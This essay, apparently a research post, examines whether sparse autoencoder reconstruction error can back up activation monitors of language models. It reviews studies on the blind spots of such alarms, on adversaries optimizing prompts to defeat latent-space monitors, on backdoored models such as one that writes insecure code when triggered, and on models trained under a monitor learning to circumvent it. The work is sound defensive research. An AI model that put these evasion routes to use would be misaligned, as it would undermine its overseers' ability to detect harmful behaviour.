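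Two papers report exceptions. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that latents did better than the network's hidden states on safety-related classification tasks. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that latents involved in refusing requests helped linear probes generalize to unfamiliar adversarial prompts. As with SAEgis, the researchers had selected a relevant group of latents. Latents may be more useful when a defender knows which ones matter than when a classifier has to search through all of them.

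It is also unclear how much these comparisons reveal about the dictionaries. In an online discussion of the DeepMind result, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a complete SAE might not produce better probes, because a linear probe can already find the best direction for the task it is trained on. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. Marks's argument implies that poor probe results alone can't show that a dictionary is incomplete. But a defender choosing between detectors has good reason to prefer the raw probe, whatever the cause of the gap.

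### Comparing the three signals

Without labelled examples of attacks, latents and raw activations performed about equally well on both unfamiliar images and the quirky models. With labelled examples, raw activations were usually better at detecting harmful prompts, while latents did better when SAEgis was applied to a new kind of image. The size of the reconstruction error failed as a signal in the one study that tested it.

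That comparison somewhat favoured the latents and raw activations over the error, because the researchers used 100 attacked images for the first two. They used the images to find which latents changed under attack, but for the error they used only its overall size, not its direction.

The direction of the error vector could matter a great deal. Suppose the vector has 4,096 coordinates and a squared length of 100, spread evenly over all directions. Its typical size along any one direction is then about 0.16. An attack that adds 1 along one direction raises the squared length by only about 1%, too little to distinguish from normal variation between inputs. But a probe that measured the error along that direction would show a change of more than six standard deviations. If Rahman's explanation is even partly right, the error vector may contain some evidence of jailbreaks that doesn't noticeably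 affect its length. A defender would need labelled attacks to find the right direction, so the result would be another supervised probe rather than a way to detect previously unseen attacks.

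## Why an abnormal activation can be reconstructed well

An error alarm depends on how well the SAE reconstructs an activation, not on how common similar activations are. Training links the two only loosely, because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction of common activations but has no term that penalizes accurate reconstruction of rare ones.

### What an error threshold accepts

The acceptance region of an anomaly score is the set of activations that it passes as normal. For the squared error with a threshold $\tau$, this is every $x$ with $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \le \tau$. If the SAE may use up to $K$ latents and always finds the best code, an activation is in the region whenever some set $S$ of $K$ latents, with strengths $z_i \ge 0$, satisfies

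$$\Bigl\|x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\,d_i\Bigr\|_2^2 \le \tau$$

where $d_i$ is the dictionary direction of latent $i$. As Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out, the reconstructions that a set of latents can produce form a cone, because each strength can be any non-negative number. The acceptance region contains every activation within a distance $\sqrt{\tau}$ of one of these cones, whether or not the latents in $S$ have ever been active together. A real encoder sometimes misses the best code, so its acceptance region is smaller.

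An SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, has about $2^{600}$ cones, one for each possible set of active latents. Training on 2 billion tokens can cover at most 2 billion of them, or about $2^{31}$. More than half of the possible groups of just four latents also never occur in training, because there are about $3 \times 10^{15}$ such groups and 2 billion tokens with 64 active latents each contain only $1.3 \times 10^{15}$, counting repeats. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) also trained on 2 billion tokens, but their SAEs had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active, which gives about $2^{1075}$ cones.

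An SAE can't reconstruct every activation well. If an activation of 4,096 numbers points in a random direction, even the best 64 of the 16,384 latents would almost certainly leave at least 75% of its squared length unexplained, which is far more than SAEs usually leave on ordinary text. An alarm based on reconstruction error should therefore detect random noise easily, but it is much worse at detecting abnormal activations built from the same parts as normal ones.

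A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose an SAE has two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that its training data contain only the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), so the latents never fire together. One encoder that reconstructs both perfectly is

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

If an attack produces the activation (3, 3), this encoder gives both latents a strength of 3, and the error is zero. But another encoder fits the training data equally well:

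$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

On (3, 3) it turns both latents off, so the squared error is 18. The two encoders are equally good by the training loss, but one misses the attack completely and the other gives a strong signal. A defender can't tell from the error on normal data which one they have.

Real SAEs have latents that rarely fire together. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that many latents respond to only part of a continuous concept. For example, different latents respond most strongly to different days of the week. For years, some latents respond to the last digit and others to the decade. An activation that combined the latents for several different last digits would make no sense as a year, even though each of its parts also occurs in normal activations.

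The same research suggests another way for an abnormal activation to get a low error. The model represents the days of the week roughly as points around a circle, while an SAE's reconstructions form cones with flat sides. Suppose normal activations lie on a circle of radius 5, and two latents point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The SAE can reconstruct the normal activation (3, 4) exactly, but it can also reconstruct (1, 1), well inside the circle, and (30, 40), far outside it. A dictionary that can represent a curved set of activations must also be able to represent many points that aren't on the curve.

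### Autoencoders that reconstruct anomalies

Ordinary autoencoders have the same problem. Bhattad, Rock and Forsyth (2018), in *Detecting Anomalous Faces with 'No Peeking' Autoencoders*, observed that training an autoencoder to reproduce faces doesn't train it to reproduce cats badly. It may learn a compression that works for both. They called this "peeking" because the reconstruction copies unusual details from the input instead of replacing them with typical ones.

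One way to keep an image autoencoder from simply copying an abnormal input is to hide a patch of the image and compare the autoencoder's guess with the hidden content. In a test where faces with glasses counted as anomalies, the errors on hidden patches gave an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.508 for the autoencoder's code under the same distance measure. An SAE receives the whole activation as input, so only its dictionary and the limit on active latents can stop it from copying an abnormal one.

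Bouman and Heskes (2025) studied how far from the training data an autoencoder can still reconstruct well, in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*. They began with linear autoencoders, which compress $n$ numbers into $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $n$, and expand them again. A fully trained one projects each input onto the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most. The projection doesn't change an input that already lies in the subspace those directions span, so its error is zero however far it is from the data. If the training points lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (5, 5), and $d$ is 1, the autoencoder also reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly.

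Bouman and Heskes show that an autoencoder with ReLU units can do the same on this sort of diagonal data. They also trained small ReLU networks on 100 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, and found an area well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. They attribute this to the network acting like a linear one beyond the edge of the data, where no more units switch on or off. When the training points formed two clusters, the error was also low in an area between them. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did not extrapolate in this way, but they could still reconstruct points between the clusters too well.

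In a more realistic test, they trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 that compressed each image to a code of two numbers. They searched the possible codes for an area of low error away from the training images, then decoded a point from it. The resulting image shared some features with the digits but didn't look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A detector based on reconstruction error would therefore have rated this image as more normal than every training image.

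The failure occurred only with some choices of digits and random starting points. In some runs, the low-error areas vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that an autoencoder can seem to work well while having a serious blind spot, and that a defender without examples of the anomalies can't reliably tell whether it has one.

These results apply to SAEs only indirectly. The autoencoders in the study limited the size of the code, whereas an SAE has a very large code but limits how many latents can be active. But an SAE is also linear as long as the same latents stay active. In a TopK SAE without bias terms, multiplying an activation by 3 multiplies every latent's score by 3, so the SAE selects the same latents and its reconstruction is also three times as long. The squared error becomes nine times as large, but the unexplained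 fraction, measured from zero, stays the same. An alarm based on the raw error would therefore probably detect the change, unless the original error was tiny, while one based on the unexplained fraction would not.

### Synthetic activations made of real latents

One way to explore the acceptance region is to choose some latents, give them plausible strengths and decode them, which produces an activation exactly on one of the SAE's cones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) made activations this way in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* and tested whether GPT-2 small processed them like real ones.

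They moved a real activation in steps towards a target and measured how much the model's final activations changed. The change is usually small at first and then rises sharply. They recorded where it rose most steeply for five kinds of target. Three were synthetic, made by replacing the active latents in a real activation's code with random latents, with latents that fired about as often as the originals, or with latents chosen mainly so that their directions overlapped in a realistic way.

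They compared each kind of target with real activations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Target | Average distance at the steepest rise | Difference from real targets, measured by distance | Difference from real targets, measured by share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
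| Another real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point with realistic mean and covariance | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents with similar firing rates | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents with realistic overlaps | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

When the position of the steepest rise is measured by distance, latents with realistic overlaps are by far the closest match to real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation isn't just a "bag of SAE latents". But when the position is measured as a share of the way to the target, random latents match slightly better than those with realistic overlaps. Some of the difference in the first measurement therefore came from how far away the targets were.

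A second experiment gives clearer evidence that an SAE can express activations that the model handles differently from real ones. Real activations sit on a "plateau", where small changes have little effect on the model's output. Small changes to synthetic activations had a larger effect, even when the chosen latents had realistic overlaps. SAE reconstruction error accounted for very little of this difference. The tests covered only the last token of ten-token prompts at one early layer, and they didn't measure whether the SAE's encoder would recover the chosen latents.

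These results also limit how much an attacker gains from the $2^{600}$ combinations. An attack has to make the model produce a useful harmful answer, and an arbitrary collection of latents may only disrupt its output. An attacker can use only the part of the acceptance region that supports the harmful behaviour and also escapes the monitor, and nobody has measured the size of that part.

### Steering vectors and misleading latents

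An abnormal input can also activate familiar latents for the wrong reasons. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to make one is to average the difference in activations across pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, made such a vector from 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and ran it through a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

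The SAE's two strongest latents had strengths of 95.0 and 36.3. A vector of zeros gave 89.1 and 35.9 for the same latents, so most of the apparent interpretation came from the encoder's bias terms and had nothing to do with corrigibility.

This happens because real activations share some components that hardly depend on the prompt. For instance, they are strongly negative along the top latent's direction, so the encoder adds a bias of 86.2 to bring that latent's score back to about zero. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help because it doesn't restore the missing component.

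Steering vectors can also require negative strengths, which SAEs don't allow. Among the latents active on either side of the prompt pairs, 51.2% were stronger for the prompts that the method subtracts. The SAE may give such a latent a strength of zero and may also activate an irrelevant latent that points in nearly the opposite direction. In one example, the two latents' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.82.

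A monitor would normally encounter the steering vector only after someone had added it to a real activation, which keeps the shared component in place. The effect on the error depends on the activation. Suppose an SAE has directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the steering vector is (−3, 0). Adding it to (5, 4) gives (2, 4), which the SAE can reconstruct exactly. Adding it to (1, 4) gives (−2, 4), for which the best reconstruction is (0, 4), with a squared error of 4. The same intervention can therefore raise the error on one token but not on another. Weakening a latent that is already active does not change the error as long as the latent's strength stays above zero.

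### Ordinary activations that reconstruct badly

The opposite mistake is to flag activations that are normal for the model but unlike those the SAE was trained on, as in the earlier examples of long passages and clinical text. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that a general-purpose SAE for an image model didn't reliably reconstruct activations from some standard image collections, including photographs of aircraft. The researchers propose using the unexplained fraction to decide when to trust the SAE, and not intervening on the model when the fraction is high. This seems a sensible use of the error, because the decision doesn't depend on whether an attack or an unfamiliar image caused the bad reconstruction.

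Some failures affect only a few tokens. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) tested whether SAEs trained on a base model also work on its chat version, and vice versa. They didn't transfer at all on the first version of Gemma 2B. On Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model they mostly did, but they failed on a group of activations with unusually large norms, less than 1% of the total, that included the marker at the start of each text. If an alarm used the highest token score, this marker alone could make every prompt look suspicious. A defender can exclude the marker's position, but then the alarm doesn't protect that position.

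Badly reconstructed normal activations also make attacks harder to catch, because the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them. The routine sentence from earlier has a squared error of 100. With a threshold of 400, an attacker can add a component of length up to about 17 without being flagged, if the dictionary doesn't represent the component and it is at right angles to the existing error. If the operator has to raise the threshold to 900 because of unfamiliar but harmless traffic, the limit rises to about 28.

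### Unusual behaviour with ordinary activations

A more basic objection is that a model might do something unusual while all its activations stay ordinary. This came up in the online discussion of the long-passage tests in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations* (Anders and Bloom, 2024). One participant said that SAEs' poor performance off-distribution made them less suitable for detecting a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it can safely stop. Another replied that a model's behaviour can be off-distribution while its activations are not. A model that pursues the wrong goal in a new situation might still represent that situation in a completely familiar way.

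A model might have a hidden tendency to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions the year 2027. At an early layer, its activations represent the year and a request for code, both of which are common. At a later layer, they represent code with a security flaw, as they would in a tutorial about such flaws. Only the connection between the two is abnormal, and it is in the model's weights. An SAE applied to one layer at a time may therefore reconstruct every activation well.

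Research on fine-tuning makes this more plausible. Galichin and colleagues applied SAEs trained on six base models to the corresponding chat models. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Changing the text therefore affected reconstruction more than the training that taught the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

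Fine-tuning had little effect on how well the activations could be reconstructed, even though it substantially changed which latents were active on some tokens. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For these tokens, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active latents, only about 18 to 67 of them would be the same.

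They found a similar pattern for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They approximated the direction that controls refusal by combining the 64 latents of the base model's SAE that rose most on harmful requests in the chat model. Removing this direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers from about 100% to 10%. Only 5 of these latents were also among the 64 that rose most in the base model, so the new behaviour came largely from using existing latents in new circumstances. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the true direction, so the behaviour may also have involved something that these latents didn't represent.

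Reinforcement learning can also change behaviour through a few existing directions. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a small Qwen model through training on mathematics and found large changes in only about ten latents. Adding the directions of the strengthened latents to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% under strict grading, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. The improvement came mostly from giving answers in the required format. These results are weak evidence about reconstruction error on unfamiliar activations, because the SAE's training data included activations from the trained versions.

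Even prompts found by optimization may produce activations that an SAE represents fairly well. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) compares several ways of adapting a prompt to a task, including prompt tuning, which places learned vectors before the text, and GEPA, which rewrites the instructions in words. Replacing an internal state with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's F1 score on the task by at most 0.014. Copying exact states between models using the two methods closed 92% of the gap between their predictions, and copying SAE reconstructions closed 87%. In some early layers, though, the SAE's error was larger than the whole change caused by the adapted prompt, so an alarm there would have had to detect a change smaller than the SAE's usual error.

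An alarm for obfuscated activations only needs to catch behaviour that avoids the representation the monitor was trained on, but an alternative representation can be ordinary too. For example, a model could represent instructions for a burglary as a lesson in locksmithing, using common activations that the monitor has correctly learned to treat as harmless.

Another reply is to look for anomalies in the computation instead of in the activations. *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (2023) describes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to look for outliers in how a model handles normal data. Two models can give the same answer to the same question for different reasons, and the aim is to detect when the reason is abnormal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that SAEs and similar methods identify which latents are active but not which mechanisms are, because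 the mechanisms are in the network's weights.

Some methods are meant to measure the mechanisms more directly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how strongly two examples depend on the same parts of a model's weights. The defender compares each new input with a trusted set on which the model is known to behave normally. The method flags an input as anomalous if the model's output on it depends on different weights from those that matter for the trusted examples. Johnston and colleagues' one striking success with a method of this kind also supports this reply, but it came from a different signal and gives no reason to expect reconstruction error to reveal the same anomalies.

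### Why a perfect density model wouldn't be enough

Modeling the probability density of activations directly, for example with a diffusion model, could help detect unseen combinations of latents. If two latents never fire together in the training data, the model could assign their combination a low probability. However, Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a flawless density model can't be relied on to detect anomalies, because probability density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

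For continuous data, density is probability per unit of volume. If one changes the coordinates with an invertible function $f$, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

where the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Suppose a measurement between 0 and 1 falls in the lower half 90% of the time. If it is evenly spread within each half, the density is 1.8 in the lower half and 0.2 in the upper half, so a detector that flags low density flags the upper half. Now stretch the lower half to 18 times its length and leave the upper half as it was. The same 90% of cases are spread over a length of 9, so their density is 0.1, while the density of the upper half is still 0.2. The detector now flags the common cases, although the new coordinates contain exactly the same information.

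Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the data points, there is a change of coordinates under which density gives that ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Looking for typical density instead of high density doesn't avoid the problem.

The argument assumes that an ideal detector's output shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates. That is reasonable if the coordinates are arbitrary, but a defender might have reason to prefer some of them. The later layers of a language model are more sensitive to some changes in activations than to others, so a distance that reflects this sensitivity could be more meaningful than one in coordinates chosen to make the detector fail. The theorem shows that density alone can't justify the choice of coordinates,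 but it leaves open whether density works well in the ones people actually use.

The proofs also assume continuous data with a density above zero everywhere. Activations take continuous values, but the model computes them from discrete text, so their exact distribution is not smooth. If an attack produces activations that normal text could never produce, no invertible change of coordinates can give them a density above zero under the distribution of normal data. Other researchers working at the same time assumed that normal data and anomalies don't overlap, and attributed the failures of density-based detectors to inaccurate models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes the two overlap, and that anomalies often have some small probability under the distribution of normal data anyway.

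Reconstruction error, like a density, depends on the choice of coordinates. If an error vector is (0.1, 3), its squared length is 9.01, nearly all of it from the second coordinate. Multiplying the first coordinate by 100 gives (10, 3), with a squared length of 109, most of it from the first. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because rescaling a coordinate also rescales its variance, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can still alter how activations are ranked.

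Le Lan and Dinh suggest comparing two densities instead. If $p$ describes normal data and $q$ describes some background distribution, the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the same in any coordinates, because stretching rescales both densities by the same factor. In the example above, with a uniform background over the original range, the ratio is 1.8 for the lower half and 0.2 for the upper half both before and after the stretch. Choosing $q$ is difficult because it amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. For activations, a defender could estimate $q$ from known attacks, random noise or a broad sample of unusual text, and each choice would flag different activations.

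## What completeness is worth against an adversary who optimizes

A natural response to these failures is to want a better dictionary, since an attacker would seem unable to hide anything from an SAE that accounted for everything in a model's activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone requires a claim about all of its features, and that a method that listed every feature would be a significant step towards making such claims.

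But a dictionary can be complete in several senses, and they don't protect against the same things.

### Three meanings of completeness

The weakest sense of completeness is sample completeness, which means low error on a sample of activations. The unexplained fraction measures this, but because it is an average, errors on rare activations barely change it. If an SAE lost everything about one activation in 10,000, the unexplained fraction would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points.

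Reachable completeness means low error on every activation the network can produce. A language model reads discrete tokens in a limited context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is far too large to test. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. A claim of reachable completeness therefore has to rely on how the SAE generalizes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) concludes that the reconstruction objective doesn't explicitly guarantee how latents behave outside the training distribution.

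Causal completeness means that the dictionary captures everything the network uses. One measure of it is the increase in the model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* calls the splice cost. A dictionary with a large error could still be causally complete if the network didn't use whatever was in the error, and even a tiny error could contain exactly what the network needed for some rare task. Splice cost is an average over a sample, so a low value on ordinary text wouldn't rule out an error of the second kind.

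An SAE can explain most of the variance in its inputs without recovering the directions that generated them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations of 100 numbers, each a combination of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. Three types of SAE, given the right number of latents and the right sparsity, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test, so the failure isn't inevitable, but explained variance alone wouldn't have revealed it.

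*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports a similar result for a real network. It compared 15 dictionaries by how well a direction from each could steer the model. The dictionary with the lowest error left 2.3% of the variance unexplained. The best one for steering left 6.7%, which was worse than average, and only 10.5% of its latents were ever active.

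*Math for AI safety* (2026) asks whether an SAE finds the features a network uses or just a coordinate system that makes its activations easier to describe. Classical theorems guarantee that the dictionary is unique, up to the order and scale of its directions, when the codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are well spread. Features in real networks tend to occur together, so these theorems don't apply directly.

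### Security as a condition on sets

Let $R$ be the set of activations the network can reach, $B$ the activations that support the harmful behaviour, $Q$ those on which the monitor stays quiet, and $A$ the acceptance region of the error alarm. The monitor and alarm together are secure if

$$R \cap B \cap Q \cap A = \varnothing$$

Every reachable activation that supports the behaviour must trigger the monitor or the alarm. If the behaviour depends on many tokens and layers, each element of these sets should be the full collection of activations for a prompt instead of a single vector.

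A single exception breaks the condition. Averages such as recall are useful against attackers who don't adapt, but an adversary who optimizes searches for exceptions.

Suppose a network can reach only 1,000 activations, of which 20 support the behaviour, and the monitor catches 17 of those 20. If an SAE reconstructs 900 of the 1,000 well, but none of the three that the monitor misses, the system is secure because high reconstruction error flags all three. A better SAE that reconstructs 990 well, including two of those three, makes the system insecure because an adversary can use the two that neither check catches.

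Sample completeness can't settle whether the condition holds, because it says nothing about the activations outside the sample.

Under reachable completeness, the alarm adds no protection. Every reachable activation has an error below the threshold, so the alarm never sounds. $R$ then lies inside $A$, and the condition reduces to $R \cap B \cap Q = \varnothing$, which is the condition for the monitor to be secure on its own.

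Causal completeness is more useful, but not for the error alarm. If the dictionary captures everything the network uses, whatever supports the behaviour must appear somewhere in the latents, where a second monitor could in principle detect it. Building that monitor would require knowing which latents, or which combinations of them, support the behaviour.

The error alarm works only if the dictionary reconstructs ordinary activations well but is too incomplete to reconstruct the harmful ones that the monitor misses. SAE training, as described earlier, doesn't optimize for this combination.

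### A fuller dictionary gives fewer warnings

Suppose a developer adds directions to a dictionary, keeps the old ones, and allows the same number of latents to be active. Every earlier code is still available, so the lowest possible error on any activation can't increase. If the threshold doesn't change and the encoder finds the best code, the acceptance region can grow but not shrink.

In practice the error on ordinary text would fall too, and the operator could lower the threshold. Whether the lower threshold makes up for the larger dictionary depends on which directions the developer added. With the toy dictionary (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (2, 0, 1) has a squared error of 1. Adding the direction (0, 0, 1) reduces the error to zero, so no threshold can catch the activation.

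Something like this may already happen with image models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that TopK SAEs reconstruct out-of-distribution inputs well. This helps anyone using an SAE to interpret unfamiliar images, but it makes reconstruction error a weaker signal that an input is off-distribution.

In the toy case, the information has moved from the error to the third latent, so a defender who knows what that latent means can still raise an alarm. As the dictionary becomes more complete, the defence therefore depends more on interpreting the latents correctly.

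An activation is hard to read correctly partly because it can have several sparse codes. A dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is then 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the sum of the third and fourth. Both codes use two latents and leave no error, yet they share no latents. If the first pair represents a lesson in locksmithing and the second a burglary, a defender can't use the error to determine which reading is right.

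*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that a dictionary can approximate a model's activations well without determining a unique code for each one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separate finding the dictionary from finding the codes once the dictionary is known. Even when the dictionary is recovered perfectly, different sparse codes can produce the same activation unless the dictionary's directions meet a further condition.

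The latents can also be harder to use than the activations they describe. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that on Imagenette, a small photo dataset, a linear classifier on the original representation reached an F1 score of about 0.998 on its training data. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The linear classifier had more supervision, which probably explains part of the gap.

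Deliberate interference is a bigger concern. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found that tiny changes to the input could manipulate the SAE's concept-based interpretation in most of the scenarios they tested, without notably affecting the model's own activations. They conclude that SAE concepts may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing. This is discouraging for a defender who has replaced error warnings with latent readings, because the readings can change while the activations they are supposed to describe stay almost the same.

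### Attackers with and without access to the detector

An outside attacker who can only send text can produce only the activations that some prompt produces. Adding steering vectors to activations requires access to the model. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under fairly realistic assumptions about the model, the probability that any prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation is zero. Even if someone chose the vector to produce a match at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

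An experimenter might find a steered activation in $B \cap Q \cap A$ that no prompt can reach, which is a reason not to treat demonstrations on steered activations as evidence about ordinary users. Such demonstrations can also overstate how well an alarm works. If steering tends to produce stranger activations than prompts do, an alarm that catches steered activations may do worse against prompts.

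However, the theorem only rules out exact matches. Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation would also, almost surely, produce something that no prompt reproduces, but the difference would be too small to matter. An attacker only needs an activation close enough to have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three open models and found none, but this is weaker evidence than a proof.

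Counting prompts also leaves open whether long prompts can come close to every part of activation space, though it shows that short ones can't. A grid with just two values for each of 4,096 coordinates has about $10^{1233}$ points. There are far fewer ten-token prompts than that, but about $10^{1410}$ prompts of 300 tokens.

An attacker without access to the detector learns only from how the service responds, such as whether it refuses a request or suspends an account, and each attempt carries some risk. An error alarm probably helps most in this setting, although the acceptance region is large enough that some attacks will fall inside it by luck.

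An attacker with access can check whether a prompt passes before sending it, so failed attempts set the attacker back much less. Access may also be easier to get than it sounds, because the *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* dictionaries are public. An operator who builds an alarm on one of them can keep only the monitor, the scoring rule and the threshold secret. Bailey and colleagues found that optimization can defeat latent-space monitors, including those based on SAEs, though in one domain this reduced task performance.

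Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has even more access, but they can simply switch off the reconstruction error alarm, so the alarm is relevant only where the operator controls the model.

### Detecting an attack and classifying it

Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that detecting these inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly, although it seems as though it should be.

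In Tramèr's setting, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version of that input within $\epsilon$. He shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

The new classifier runs the detector and, if the detector accepts the input, uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches for any accepted input within $\epsilon/2$ of the original and uses that input's label.

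Suppose a detector is robust at distance 8 and an attacker changes a picture of a cat by 4. If the detector rejects the changed picture, there is still at least one accepted picture within 4 of it, namely the original. Any accepted picture the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, and the detector is robust at that distance, so it must have labelled the picture "cat". The same idea appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

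Conversely, given a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$.

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector reportedly achieved 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 on a standard set of small images. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the papers had tested only attacks that weren't adapted to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several detectors. The typo, image and quirky-model tests described earlier have the same limitation, although the researchers mostly didn't claim robustness against adaptive adversaries.

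The main weakness of the reduction is its search, which may be impractically slow for a neural network, so detection could still be easier for anyone with limited computing power. Tramèr replies that data, more than computation, seems to limit current robust classifiers, and his construction needs no extra data. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses his results to show that robust learning needs less data when it combines rejection with transduction, where the learner can use the unlabelled test inputs.

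The proof also requires a true distance metric, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of token edits between two prompts qualifies. But an attacker can rewrite a prompt completely, so robustness to a small number of edits wouldn't cover many jailbreaks.

The argument is simpler, and needs no search, when the monitor has only two verdicts. Suppose it labels requests harmful or harmless, and the operator blocks anything that triggers the SAE alarm. Blocking a request amounts to labelling it harmful, so the monitor and alarm together form a classifier. If the alarm caught every evasive version of a harmful request that the monitor missed, this classifier would label all those versions correctly. The claim that an SAE alarm secures a monitor therefore needs as much evidence as the claim that a classifier of harmful requests is robust.

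### A model trained under the monitor

Developers who penalize a model whenever a monitor fires can unintentionally train it to evade the monitor. This training can change which activations are reachable and which of them support the behaviour, whereas an outside attacker has to work with a fixed model. An SAE fitted before the training may therefore no longer describe the model accurately.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) calls this "circumvention", because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, which training doesn't have. The paper distinguishes three ways a monitor can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or survive in a form that no linear probe can read.

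An experiment on an image model shows the last of these. The model learned to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background always matched the bird. The researchers wanted it to ignore the background, so they used LEACE to make the average activation at layer 9 the same for both backgrounds. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44, and a newly fitted linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

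For example, suppose a concept is present when an activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and absent when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If all four are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), and no linear probe can separate them. An SAE with one latent for each sign of each coordinate reconstructs all four activations perfectly, and each latent fires equally often in both groups. The error and the individual latents therefore look normal, and only the combination of latents reveals the concept.

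Reconstruction error might rise if the concept moves to a direction the old dictionary doesn't cover. If the concept disappears from the layer, there may be nothing unusual left to reconstruct.

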